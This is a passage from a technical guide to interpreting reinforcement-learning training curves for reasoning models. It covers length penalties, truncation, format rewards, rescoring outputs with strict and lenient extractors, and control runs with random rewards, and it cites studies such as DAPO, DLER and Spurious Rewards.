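The penalty can work well even though its curve is uninformative. Because it compares lengths within a prompt, it does not penalize a hard problem that needs 10,000 tokens more than an easy one that needs 500. A correct answer always earns at least 0.6 at this α, more than any wrong one. Arora and Zanette trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for only 100 steps. They measured token use directly and found that it fell by about 50% on GSM8K with similar accuracy, 30% on MATH with a loss of one point, and 16%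 on AIME 2024 with slightly higher accuracy. They also did not divide advantages by the standard deviation, so α kept its effect.

### When truncation counts as a wrong answer

A hard cut-off changes what "correct" means. A response that is halfway through a sound solution when it reaches the limit has no final answer, so the verifier scores it as wrong. The reward is then a product:

$$\text{reward} = \text{share of responses that finish} \times \text{accuracy of the finished ones}$$

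Suppose that at the start of training, 40% of responses finish within 4,000 tokens, 80% of those are correct, and unfinished responses earn zero. The average reward is 0.32. Later, 95% finish and 72% of those are correct, so the reward has more than doubled to 0.68 even though accuracy among finished responses has fallen. With 32,000 tokens, the model might solve 70% of the problems at both points in training. Logging the share of truncated responses next to the reward shows when a rise in reward coincides with more responses finishing.

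*DAPO* treats the scores given to truncated responses as noise, because a zero for a sound but unfinished argument can train the policy against sound reasoning. Leaving truncated responses out of the loss raised the model's AIME score from 30% to 36%, and adding the soft penalty later raised it from 38% to 41%. *DAPO* added its techniques one after another, so each gain depends on the techniques already in use.

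Later results are less favourable. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), the benefit of leaving out truncated responses shrank as the limit rose to 16,000 tokens, almost disappeared at 24,000, and reversed at 32,000, where the model trained with the penalty gave shorter and better answers. This makes sense if the reasoning in truncated responses is often sound when the limit is low, but less often when it is high. *VL Norm* (2025) found neither remedy effective for a 3-billion-parameter model on a number puzzle. Leaving out truncated responses produced the longest responses, because nothing discouraged length, and the soft penalty produced the shortest, which limited performance.

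Changing the limit during a run can also make the curve jump, as it did in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run. Wen and colleagues cycled the limit between 16,384 and 8,192 tokens three times, but tested every checkpoint at 16,384. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model went from 28.2% on AIME 2024 with 12,333 tokens to 40.4% with 7,093 after the third tightening, and to 43.6% with 10,049 after the limit was relaxed again. Response length lagged the limit by 100 to 200 steps. When they tightened the limit faster, accuracy dropped sharply. The test still allowed 16,384 tokens, so truncation during testing can't explain the drop.

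### DLER and the cost of shorter answers

Many length penalties have lowered accuracy, as the 4,000-token bonus in the *GDPO* experiments did on AIME. In *DLER*, Liu and colleagues argue that the optimiser caused more of this loss than the penalty did. They used the simplest penalty, a hard cut-off at 4,000 tokens, with batch-wide normalisation, dynamic sampling and a looser cap on how much an update can raise a token's probability. They trained on 40,000 competition problems with 16 rollouts per prompt, then tested with 16 samples per problem and a 32,000-token limit.

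| Benchmark | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 84.3% → 87.0% | 5,500 → 1,652 | 93.6% → 94.2% | 3,999 → 1,634 |
| AIME 2024 | 29.8% → 34.4% | 16,916 → 3,551 | 55.4% → 55.6% | 13,241 → 3,230 |
| AMC | 62.0% → 70.5% | 10,967 → 2,537 | 82.9% → 84.4% | 7,461 → 2,512 |
| Minerva | 38.4% → 43.6% | 7,494 → 2,029 | 49.8% → 53.9% | 5,199 → 2,058 |
| Olympiad | 44.1% → 48.3% | 11,620 → 2,563 | 58.2% → 60.5% | 8,837 → 2,592 |

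The length limit in testing was eight times the limit in training, so truncation explains few of the starting models' errors. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model used 75% fewer tokens with no change in accuracy. The smaller model also used fewer tokens, and its accuracy rose on every benchmark.

Liu and colleagues tried three more elaborate penalties with the same recipe. Each gave a different balance of length and accuracy, but none produced answers that were both shorter and more accurate than those from the hard cut-off. The hard cut-off also took the least compute to train with, because generation stops at the limit. The recipe can still reduce accuracy, however. An 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model trained with a 6,000-token limit lost 2.9 points on AIME and 0.4 on MATH, with small gains on other benchmarks. Liu and colleagues attribute the losses to public training data that were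 too weak for a strong model.

*DLER* also claims that short answers make better use of test-time computation, because a team can sample many at once. The trained 7-billion-parameter model took 85 seconds per problem to solve 83.3% of the AIME problems at least once, while the original took 221. But the trained model needed 256 attempts per problem and the original only 16. At their average response lengths, that is roughly 830,000 tokens per problem for the trained model and 210,000 for the original. The trained model was faster because its responses ran in parallel, but a team that pays by the token would have spent less with the original. For the smaller model, training reduced the tokens needed to reach 80% from about 1.1 million to about 450,000.

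### Whether there is a best length

If a length penalty shortens responses without reducing accuracy, the unpenalised responses may have been too long. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, tested this by training families of policies from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and two Qwen3 models. The policies in each family differed only in how they controlled length. Every run had a 16,000-token training limit, and runs on the same model and task had the same number of steps. They evaluated the policies on four maths benchmarks and, for the DeepSeek model, two coding benchmarks.

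In many of these settings, accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the best policy trained with a length penalty scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens, while the one trained without a penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000. Each score averages 64 samples per problem, though AIME 2024 is a small problem set. For Qwen3-1.7B, however, training without a penalty worked about as well as training with the best penalty. On AIME 2025, both Qwen models kept improving with length, one from 27.4% to 35.6% and the other from 13.3% to 21.5%. The best length therefore depends on the model and the difficulty of the problems, and a team has to find it by trying several penalty strengths.

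Nohara and colleagues also counted how often the most common answer to a problem was correct. This share generally kept rising with length even where average accuracy fell, because individual responses differed from the most common answer more often. For example, suppose a model with short responses solves one problem 95% of the time and another 5% of the time. A model with long responses solves each 45% of the time, and its wrong answers are all different. The short model has the higher average accuracy, 50% against 45%, but a majority vote, which picks the most common answer, solves one problem with the short model and both with the long one. A team that uses majority votes in deployment should choose its length penalty by majority-vote accuracy.

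Most of their runs used a penalty called ALP, which charges each response β times its length times the policy's current accuracy on the prompt. On any prompt with at least one success, the average reward is

$$\text{accuracy} \times (1 - \beta \times \text{average length})$$

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 − βL, where L is its length in tokens, and a wrong answer earns 0. With β = 0.0001 and correct answers averaging 4,000 tokens, a 25-point gain in accuracy raises the mean reward by only 15 points. If the average is above 10,000 tokens, correct answers earn a negative reward on average, so the mean reward falls as the policy solves more problems.

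The logged response lengths were also misleading for one method, which sampled 16 responses and trained on the 8 shortest. The code averaged length over only those 8, so early in training the plot showed shorter responses than the baseline's solely because the longer ones had been discarded. The average should include every sampled response.

### Comparing models at equal length

A team can check any run whose reward depends on length by plotting accuracy against the token limit for the starting and trained models. It samples several responses per held-out problem from each model with a generous limit and records each response's length. For each smaller limit, it then counts the correct responses that fit within it. The team doesn't need to sample again for each limit, provided the prompt doesn't state the limit, because a cut-off doesn't change the tokens before it. The invented figures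 below are for a run with a hard cut-off at 4,000 tokens.

| Token limit | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4% | 22% |
| 4,000 | 14% | 49% |
| 8,000 | 31% | 55% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 56% |
| 32,000 | 56% | 56% |

Accuracy rises by 35 points at the token limit used in training, and the reward curve would show a similar gain, but at 32,000 tokens the gain is zero. The model learned to reach the same answers sooner, which may be useful, but it doesn't solve more problems. If the trained model had levelled off at 62%, six points of the gain would have remained at 32,000 tokens.

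Comparing models under the same length limit is safer than comparing them within length buckets. When a verifier scores the responses, the same bucket can contain different problems for each model, depending on which ones it finds easy. The starting model might use 3,000 tokens only on easy problems, while the trained model uses 3,000 on hard ones too. The trained model would then look worse in that bucket despite being better on every problem. Singhal and colleagues' buckets have the same problem because they pool different prompts. For open-ended replies, a team can instead pair responses to the same prompt whose lengths differ by less than, say, 10%, and ask an independent judge to choose between them.

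Comparing two training methods at equal length means comparing policies with similar average lengths. A penalised policy averaging 6,000 tokens and an unpenalised one averaging 12,000 differ in both method and length. Nohara and colleagues trained policies with each method at several penalty strengths, which gives a curve of performance against length for each method. The method with the higher curve at a given length is better at that length.

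The last step is to rescore with a longer limit, in case the chosen one still cuts off useful work. Nohara and colleagues doubled theirs from 32,000 tokens to 64,000 and found the same peak in accuracy. The share of truncated responses barely fell, so most responses that ran past 32,000 tokens also ran past 64,000, and more room would probably not have helped. If accuracy keeps rising when the limit doubles, the limit is still affecting the scores, and the team should double it again before comparing the models.

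## Format rewards and rescoring the same outputs

A correct response within the token limit can still receive no reward if the verifier fails to find its answer. Most maths verifiers contain an extractor, a short program that searches the response for a fixed pattern, such as a number inside the LaTeX command `\boxed{}` or after the marker `####`. If a response ends with "so she earns 18 dollars a day", an extractor that reads only boxes finds no answer, and the verifier marks the response wrong. When training teaches the policy to box its answers, its reward rises even if it solves the same problems as before.

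### Two ways format enters the reward

Some developers pay for format openly, with a bonus that a team can log and subtract like any other shaping term.

Other rewards have no format term, but the verifier gives credit only for a correct answer in the required place. The average reward is then a product, much like the one for a hard length limit:

$$\text{reward} = \text{share of responses with an extractable answer} \times \text{accuracy of those answers}$$

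Suppose a policy solves 70% of its problems throughout a run, while the share of responses with an extractable answer rises from 15% to 100%. The reward then rises from 0.105 to 0.70, and the dashboard will probably label this curve "accuracy". The reward has no separate format term to subtract, so the team has to log the extraction rate separately.

Many runs combine a format bonus with an extractor that reads only boxed answers. If the bonus is 0.5, a correct answer in a box scores 1.5, a wrong answer in a box scores 0.5, and a correct answer in an ordinary sentence scores 0.

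Language bonuses behave like open format bonuses. Mistral AI's reasoning model Magistral (2025) earned an extra 0.1 when a classifier found that the problem, reasoning and answer were in the same language. At that weight, a rise in compliance from 50% to 100% adds only 0.05 to the reward curve. DeepSeek found that its language term slightly reduced performance on coding problems but left maths accuracy about the same.

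### Why the policy usually learns format first

The policy that solves 70% of its problems uses the marker only 15% of the time. If correctness and marker use are unrelated, using the marker raises a rollout's average reward from 0 to 0.70, while answering correctly raises it from 0 to only 0.15, because most correct answers lack the marker. The early updates therefore mostly teach the marker. The marker is also the same for every problem, so whatever the policy learns about it on one prompt helps on all the others. Once 95% of rollouts have the marker, a correct answer raises the average reward from 0 to 0.95.

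The curve is therefore steep early on, and its steepness depends on how the model tended to write its answers before training. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K's school maths problems with GRPO. In one run, the prompt and the reward both required the answer after `####`, and in another, both required it in `\boxed{}`. The table shows each run's validation score, computed with the extractor for that run's marker.

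| Required marker | Start | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `####` | 7.1% | 76.1% | 75.8% | 78.4% |
| `\boxed{}` | 68.8% | 75.8% | 78.0% | 77.1% |

Two runs train Qwen on the same problems and end up about level, but in the first 100 steps one curve rises by 69 points and the other by 7. Qwen already tended to box its answers. SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that used neither answer marker reliably, gained about 30 points with either one.

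The steep part of the curve is also weak evidence about the part that follows. When Chang and colleagues also accepted answers outside the marker, the `####` run had gained only 1.7 points by step 100 but 5.2 by step 300. Most of the improvement in the answers came after the curve had nearly levelled off. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) cites a similar observation from Xiaomi, that its MiMo model mainly adapted to the extractor during the first reinforcement learning steps.

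### Marking the same outputs twice

A team can separate the two kinds of gain without further training. It saves the responses that the starting and trained models give to the same held-out problems, then scores each response with two extractors. The strict extractor accepts an answer only in the required place, while the lenient one accepts it anywhere in the text.

Let $S$ be the strict accuracy, $L$ the lenient accuracy and $g = L - S$ the gap between them. Since $S = L - g$ both before training (subscript 0) and after it (subscript 1), subtracting one equation from the other gives

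$$S_1 - S_0 = (g_0 - g_1) + (L_1 - L_0)$$

The strict gain is the closing of the gap plus the lenient gain.

Chang and colleagues used a strict extractor, which takes the first number after `####`, and a lenient one, which takes the same number if there is one and otherwise the last number in the response. Over 100 steps, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's strict accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems rose from 11.1% to 75.4%, while its lenient accuracy rose from 70.7% to 75.4%. Of the 64.3-point strict gain, 59.7 points came from closing the gap between the two scores and 4.6 points from the rise in lenient accuracy.

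| Model and prompt | Strict accuracy | Strict gain | Gap closing | Lenient gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.1% → 75.4% | 64.3 | 59.7 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reworded prompt | 54.4% → 74.5% | 20.1 | 16.1 | 3.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 10.2% → 41.5% | 31.3 | 26.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7% → 91.6% | 13.9 | 14.1 | −0.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 65.6% → 85.4% | 19.9 | 15.8 | 4.1 |

(Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

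Rewording the prompt cut the small Qwen model's strict gain by more than two thirds but barely changed its lenient gain. The lenient gain is closer to what most people mean by getting better at maths.

A small formatting detail can cause the gap. In 150 of its 1,319 responses, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model put its answer after the marker but wrote a currency sign before the number, so the strict extractor couldn't read it. Accepting the sign would have removed most of that model's gap before training began, and with it most of the apparent gain from training.

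On a new set of 500 arithmetic expressions, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 11.4% by strict marking and 98.0% by lenient marking. A training curve based on strict marking would have made the model appear to be learning arithmetic that it could already do almost perfectly.

The choice of extractor can also determine whether training appears to improve pass@k. Under strict marking, the share of GSM8K problems that this model solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 95.3% to 98.6% with training. Under Math-Verify, a public program that searches the whole response, the share fell from 99.2% to 98.6%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

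If the lenient extractor always keeps the strict extractor's answer when there is one, the lenient score can never be lower than the strict score. The gap between them before training is then the most that closing it can add to the strict score, and a team can measure it before starting a run. On the MATH competition problems, where the 1.5-billion-parameter model already boxed 89% of its answers, the gap was only 0.2 points. Three training runs there raised the strict score by 2.2, 1.4 and 0.0 points and the lenient score by 2.2, 1.4 and 0.4. When the gap is this small, a team can read the strict curve without correcting for it.

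Rescoring meant to explain a training curve should use the training verifier as the strict extractor. The verifier in these runs searched only the last 300 characters and required an exact match, so it rejected 12.0 when the key was 12, while the evaluation extractor accepted it. One 7-billion-parameter model trained to box its answers gained 3.9 points under the training verifier and 0.6 under the evaluation extractor.

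### Testing whether the marker requirement caused the gain

The identity is arithmetic and holds for any two extractors, including bad ones, so it doesn't show that rewarding the marker caused the gap to close. To test that, Chang and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward for the correct answer wherever it appeared. The average strict gain over three training seeds fell from 62.68 points to 7.33. For SmolLM2, the average over two seeds fell from 31.15 points to −0.78.

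This is good evidence that the marker requirement produced most of the strict gain. However, Qwen's average combines three seeds that ranged from a loss of 10.4 points to a gain of 21.9. A policy may still drift towards or away from the marker when it earns nothing extra for using it.

A second experiment shows that a model can learn a marker while its answers get worse. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model to imitate 7,377 worked solutions, in two versions that differed only in the final marker. The model trained on `####` then used it even when the prompt asked for a box, and its strict score on boxed requests was zero. On `####` requests its strict score was about 54%, up from the untrained model's 11% in the main test, but lenient accuracy had fallen from 70% to about 55%.

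### What people found when they read the responses

A lenient extractor makes mistakes too. The last number in a response may match the key by luck, which inflates the starting model's score and makes the gap look larger than it is. The last number may also be a quantity copied from the question after the model has given its answer. Chang and colleagues therefore had two people from outside the project read 625 responses. Before seeing the key, the readers recorded the answer each response gave, and a third person settled disagreements.

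| Model and test | Strict gain | Human estimate of the gain | 95% interval for the human gain | Strict gain exceeds human gain by at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 64.3 | 2.1 to 4.8 | −27.2 to 30.4 | 33.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, GSM8K | 31.3 | 2.4 to 9.8 | −20.1 to 24.3 | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 8.5 | −9.7 to −6.6 | −33.4 to 6.3 | 2.3 |

The estimates are ranges because the readers left some responses unresolved. The intervals are much wider because the readers saw only 61 to 106 responses from each version of a model. In all three settings, the strict gain clearly overstates the improvement in the answers. Every interval for the human gain includes zero, so it is unclear whether the answers improved at all.

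The MATH row comes from models that learned to use `####` on GSM8K, where the answers are plain numbers. Some answers in MATH are fractions, negative numbers or expressions. One trained model correctly worked out −50, boxed it and then wrote `#### 50`. Another response boxed $6+9i$ and wrote `#### 69`. Among one trained model's 500 responses, 67 had a correct value in the box and a wrong one after `####`, up from 3 before training.

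The pattern is clearest on the 180 problems whose answers are not ordinary whole numbers. The untrained model wrote bare digits after the marker in 3 responses, and the trained model did so in 159. Correct answers after the marker fell from 87 to 13. The trained model seems to have learned to write digits there, which was correct for its training problems. A lenient extractor that reads the box would credit many of these responses, although a user who relied on the marker would get the wrong number. Logging how often the two extractors find different answers in the same response would reveal the problem.

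### Format gain in released models

The same method works on models that someone else trained. Lyu asked how much of the improvement on general multiple-choice questions after reinforcement learning on maths is *format gain*, which is the reported gain minus the gain found by applying one fixed extractor to both models. Format gain is therefore the gap-closing term of the identity.

Lyu generated responses from released models and their base models on up to 500 questions each from MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge. One prompt asked for a boxed letter and another did not. The reported gains come from four extractors copied from public evaluation code. The fixed extractor accepts a letter in a box, after phrases such as "the answer is", or on its own line, and counts any other response as wrong.

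The main result pools 46 combinations of model pair, benchmark, prompt and extractor across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models from the SimpleRL project. In each combination, the public extractor showed a clear gain and the fixed one could read enough of both models' responses. The gain averaged 22.5 points with the public extractor and 4.0 with the fixed one, so format gain made up 82% of the reported gain (95% interval, 77% to 87%). Including every readable combination with any change in the reported score lowers this share to 75%.

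The base models usually stated their answers in a sentence, and the trained models put them in a box more often. On these benchmarks, 27% of the base models' responses that the fixed extractor could parse contained a box, compared with 58% of the trained models' parsable responses.

The extractors disagreed widely even on identical text. These are the reported gains for one model pair on ARC-Challenge:

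| Extractor | What it reads | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | The last box | 30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | The last box | 30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | A box or a stated letter | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | A box, then letters in the text | 1.0 |
| simple-evals | A line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

The fixed extractor was probably too strict here. It missed 56 of the base model's answers, mostly options written out in full, but only 7 of the trained model's. On a sample of 80 questions, independent readers found both models right 90% of the time.

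Those readers were language models, and no person has checked the responses. Two of them read 2,720 responses without being shown which model had written each one or what the right answer was, and a third settled their disagreements. Their readings matched the fixed extractor's on 98.6% of the responses in which it found a letter. They also found answers that the extractor had missed. These were correct more often when they came from the trained models, which lowered the format share from 82% to 77%. The sample was too small to show whether that difference is real.

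The share depends heavily on the extractor and the prompt. It was 85% and 83% for the two extractors that read only boxes, but 56% for the Qwen2.5-Math extractor. It was 79% when the prompt asked for a box and 86% when it didn't. In a pilot that placed the request differently, one pair's share on MMLU was only 31%, compared with 86% and 88% under the main prompts. The pilot's base model gave no readable answer in 45% of its responses, so a large part of the gain came from stating an answer at all.

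Lyu also tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DAPO, and said in advance that a share below 40% would limit the main result to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. The share was 2.1%, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. The base model already used a box in 99% of its responses when asked for one, so training could improve its formatting very little.

The 2.1% is less reassuring than it looks, however, because most of it comes from the prompt that didn't ask for a box. With that prompt, a box-only extractor could extract answers from at most 3% of the base model's responses and 12% to 19% of the trained model's. The gain measured with it happened to be about as large as the gain measured with the fixed extractor, even though the two gave credit for different answers. The pair also differs from the smaller ones in both training recipe and size, so this one result can't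 show that format gain disappears in large models.

None of these percentages splits a published result, because Lyu used new prompts and new responses. They do show that the risk is common. Of 17 sets of multiple-choice results in 18 recent releases, at least 13 came from answers extracted from generated text. (Weak prompts and short token limits can also lower a base model's score.)

A fixed extractor can also understate a trained model's accuracy. In Lyu's small pilot with a Llama model, training moved answers out of the places the extractor checks, and measured accuracy fell by 19 points. Among responses with extractable answers, the trained model was slightly more accurate than the base model. Lyu left the pilot out of the main result because the extractor found answers in far fewer of the trained model's responses than the base model's.

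Lyu recommends reporting how often a public extractor finds an answer in the base model's responses. A team can measure this before training. In the main result, the format gain was smallest with the extractor that found answers in the most base-model responses.

### What changes inside the model

Studies of a model's internal activity also suggest that models learn format first. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into a small number of active features, many of which people can interpret. They trained one autoencoder on activations from the starting model and its later checkpoints together, so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout the run.

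In a GRPO run on maths with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, most of the change occurred in about ten features near the model's output. The features that grew stronger were active on arithmetic operators, the edges of LaTeX formulas, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps. Those that weakened were active on the objects and units in the problem and on connecting text. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

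Du and colleagues then added the strengthened features to the untrained model's activations as it wrote, without changing its weights.

| Model | Correct answer in the required tags | Tags present |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| Untrained, with features added | 19.2% | 60.0% |
| Trained | 17.5% | 53.3% |

Lenient accuracy changed only modestly. Adding the features reproduced the gain in strict accuracy, which supports the view that early training mainly taught the model how to present its answers. The label "formatting" is somewhat loose, because the features include arithmetic operators, and a model that writes more of them may be doing more arithmetic.

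Du and colleagues got a different kind of gain by restarting from the apparent plateau and training for another 2,000 steps. Lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, and strict accuracy reached the same 40.8%, with the tags present in 98% of responses. With no gap left between the two, any further gain in strict accuracy would require a gain in lenient accuracy too. They also found a small set of arithmetic features that the model needed to solve problems, but adding them to the untrained model recovered little of the improvement.

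### When a format gain is worth having

Learning to put the answer where a program can find it can be a real improvement. The prompts in Chang and colleagues' runs asked for the answer after `####`, and the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model mostly failed to put it there. A program that depends on the marker would have received a correct answer from 11% of responses before training and 75% afterwards. For that program's developer, strict accuracy correctly measures the gain as 64 points, but those 64 points shouldn't be cited as evidence that the model got better at maths.

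However, changing the prompt can produce this improvement with less compute than training. Rewording the prompt raised the untrained model's strict score from 11.1% to 54.4%, and including one worked example raised it to 55.5%. A fair test of training should therefore start from the best prompt the team can find for the untrained model.

Training a model to use one answer format can also make it worse at following requests for another. Chang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to box its answers, then asked it to write them after `####`, which it had done in 95% of responses before training. That share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five training runs and rose by 2.5 in the fifth. Nearly all the responses without the requested marker had a box instead, including 1,038 of 1,041 in the worst run. The same four runs also got worse under two rewordings of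 the request, so the decline was not due to one particular wording.

When Math-Verify scored the outputs, the box-trained and `####`-trained models were about equally accurate whichever format the prompt requested, so the box-trained models had mostly kept their maths ability but lost the ability to report answers in the requested format. A validation set that asks only for boxed answers would not reveal this loss. Training on one format does not always cause it. Before training, OLMo-2-7B followed requests for JSON and XML more than 97% of the time, and training it on one did not make it worse at the other in any of three runs. A team whose users will ask for several formats can test each one on the starting and trained models with a few hundred prompts.

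## Control runs that change or remove the reward

Rescoring saved outputs shows how a model's responses changed, but to find out which part of the reward changed them, researchers have to train again with a different reward. Chang and colleagues did this in a run that dropped the marker requirement.

### The controls in order of cost

| Control | Extra runs | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one term | One per term | Whether the result needs that term while the others are present |
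| Keep only the shaping terms | One | How much of the gain appears with no information about correctness |
| Replace the task reward with a random one | One, often longer | How much of the gain the optimiser can produce from noise |
| Repeat with new seeds and other model families | Multiplies all of the above | Whether a difference is larger than chance, and whether it depends on the starting model |

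All the runs should share the same prompts, number of steps and evaluation, and runs on the same model should start from the same checkpoint. Even then, removing a reward term takes away its incentive and, under group normalisation, also changes how strongly the other terms influence the update.

A random-reward control usually flips a coin to set the reward for each response. Shuffling the real rewards within each group of rollouts gives a closer comparison with the original run, because each group keeps its mean and standard deviation but the rewards no longer depend on which responses are correct. The reward curve also still shows how many responses the verifier accepts.

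Most of the compute for control runs goes to repeating them across seeds and models. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that each of its runs took about 24 hours on eight A100 processors, or 192 GPU-hours. A team might compare the full reward, the task reward alone, the shaping terms alone and a random reward, with three seeds on each of two models. That makes 24 runs, or about 4,600 GPU-hours at the same rate.

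### A two-by-two example

Suppose a reward combines a task reward based only on boxed answers with a bonus for using a box. The invented figures below show accuracy on held-out problems for every combination of the two.

| Task reward | Format bonus | Box-only extractor | Lenient extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 40% | 57% |
| Off | On | 58% | 58% |
| On | Off | 60% | 62% |
| On | On | 62% | 63% |

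The top row needs no training, because with both terms off the policy stays at the starting model unless the loss contains something else.

Many teams would train with both the task reward and the format bonus, then remove one at a time. Removing the task reward lowers the box-only score by 4 points, and removing the format bonus lowers it by 2. Neither term seems to matter much, even though training raised the score by 22 points, because either one alone teaches the model to use the box.

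The full table gives each term's main effect, which is its average effect with the other term off and on:

$$\text{task} = \tfrac12\big[(60-40)+(62-58)\big] = 12, \qquad \text{format} = \tfrac12\big[(58-40)+(62-60)\big] = 10$$

The two main effects always add up to the total gain. The interaction is the task reward's effect with the bonus on minus its effect with the bonus off:

$$(62-58)-(60-40) = -16$$

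A large negative interaction means that the reward terms mostly duplicate each other. Under lenient scoring, the main effects are 5 and 1 and the interaction is zero, so the terms duplicated each other only in their effect on where the model wrote its answers.

A positive interaction misleads in the opposite direction. Suppose the format bonus alone reached 41%, the task reward alone 42%, and both together 62%. Removing either would lower the score by about 20 points, so the two losses would add up to 41 points, even though the total gain was only 22. This could happen with a model that almost never puts its answer in a box, because it would then almost never earn the task reward without the format bonus.

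Interactions are harder to measure than main effects. If trained scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, one run per combination gives a standard error of 2.6 points for a main effect and 5.2 for the interaction. An interaction of −16 would be about three times its standard error, but one of −4 would need about seven seeds per combination to reach twice its standard error.

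The number of combinations to test also doubles with each added reward term. A task reward and three shaping terms have 16, but a team can start with four by switching all the shaping terms on or off together.

### Training on random and wrong rewards

Shao and colleagues replaced the task reward with several others that carry little or no information about correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, for 300 steps of GRPO with no KL penalty and tested it on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. The model scored 49.4% on it before training.

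| Reward | What earns a point | Gain at step 150 | Gain at step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Matching the known answer | 28.8 | 29.1 |
| Majority | Matching the starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| Wrong | Matching a majority answer that is incorrect | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 15.6 | 21.4 |
| Format | Any non-empty box | 22.0 | 13.8 |

(The figures for step 300 are smoothed over ten steps.)

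The random reward produced 74% of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Its training curve would not have shown this, because a coin-flip reward averages about 0.5 whatever the policy writes. The ranking also depends on the checkpoint, since the format reward was ahead of the random one at step 150 and behind it at step 300. A team should choose the step at which to compare rewards before looking at the results.

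The wrong-answer run is a less clean control because it used only the prompts on which the majority answer was incorrect, so both its problems and its reward differed from those of the other runs. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong answers are close to the right ones, so rewarding them still reinforces mostly sound reasoning. A response must also contain a readable answer to earn this reward, so the run partly rewards format.

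Random rewards raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points whether they went to 70%, 50%, 30% or 0.1% of responses, though at different speeds. At 0.1%, only about one of the 64 groups in each batch contains a rewarded response, but group normalisation gives that response an advantage of nearly 4. Giving every response a reward of zero did not change accuracy.

The results did not hold for other model families. Shao and colleagues trained eight more models with the same settings. Every reward except the random one clearly helped the two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models. On the Llama and OLMo models, random rewards, rewards for wrong answers and rewards for formatting nearly always left accuracy flat or lowered it. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with rewards for correct answers.

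### How noise could raise accuracy

Random rewards favour no response on average, so the advantages cancel out. Shao and colleagues attribute the remaining effect on training to clipping, a safeguard in both PPO and GRPO. Their trainer made eight updates from each batch of 1,024 rollouts. Clipping stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by a set fraction, typically 20%, from its value at the start of the batch.

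Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give an example with a token that starts at a probability of 0.5. Between 0.4 and 0.6, positive and negative advantages cancel. Clipping blocks the positive advantages above 0.6 and the negative ones below 0.4, so the average update moves the probability back towards that range, and it stays near 0.5.

A token that starts at a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the downward push never occurs. The upward push still occurs when the probability falls below 0.68. Over many batches, this asymmetry favours tokens that the model already prefers.

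Whether training on random rewards improves accuracy depends on the model's existing habits. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although nothing ran the code. It was correct in 60.9% of the responses with code and 28.0% of those without. Training on random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. Forcing the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python", without the training, raised its accuracy by 15 points, but the same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points.

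Shao and colleagues also tested several rewards with the added condition that the response contain no Python. With this condition, the format reward no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The wrong-answer reward still produced the same gain on MATH-500, though a smaller one on harder tests, so writing code can't be the only useful habit. OLMo2-7B-SFT already wrote code in 98% of responses and was less accurate when it did. The format reward alone lowered that model's accuracy, but with the ban on Python it raised accuracy by 8.9 points. The ban therefore made the format reward less effective for one model and more effective for the other, which a test on only one of them would have missed.

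The evidence for clipping as the cause is weaker. When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, but results varied so much between seeds that some runs improved by chance. They called the explanation a conjecture in June 2025, but presented the clipping bias as a finding in the abstract of their February 2026 revision.

### What a matching gain establishes

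A random reward can produce 21.4 points of the 29.1-point gain, so those points are not evidence that the model learned anything from correct answers. Only the remaining 7.7 points need another explanation, and a team would need several seeds to be confident of that difference.

Two rewards can produce similar scores by changing the model in different ways, so the model may have learned more from the correct reward than the 7.7-point difference suggests. The next table divides the MATH-500 problems by whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code before training and at step 150.

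| Before → after | Correct reward: problems | Change in accuracy | Random reward: problems | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code → code | 165 | +8.5 | 268 | −3.3 |
| Code → words | 160 | +20.0 | 57 | +12.3 |
| Words → code | 72 | +50.0 | 142 | +45.1 |
| Words → words | 103 | +60.2 | 33 | +48.5 |

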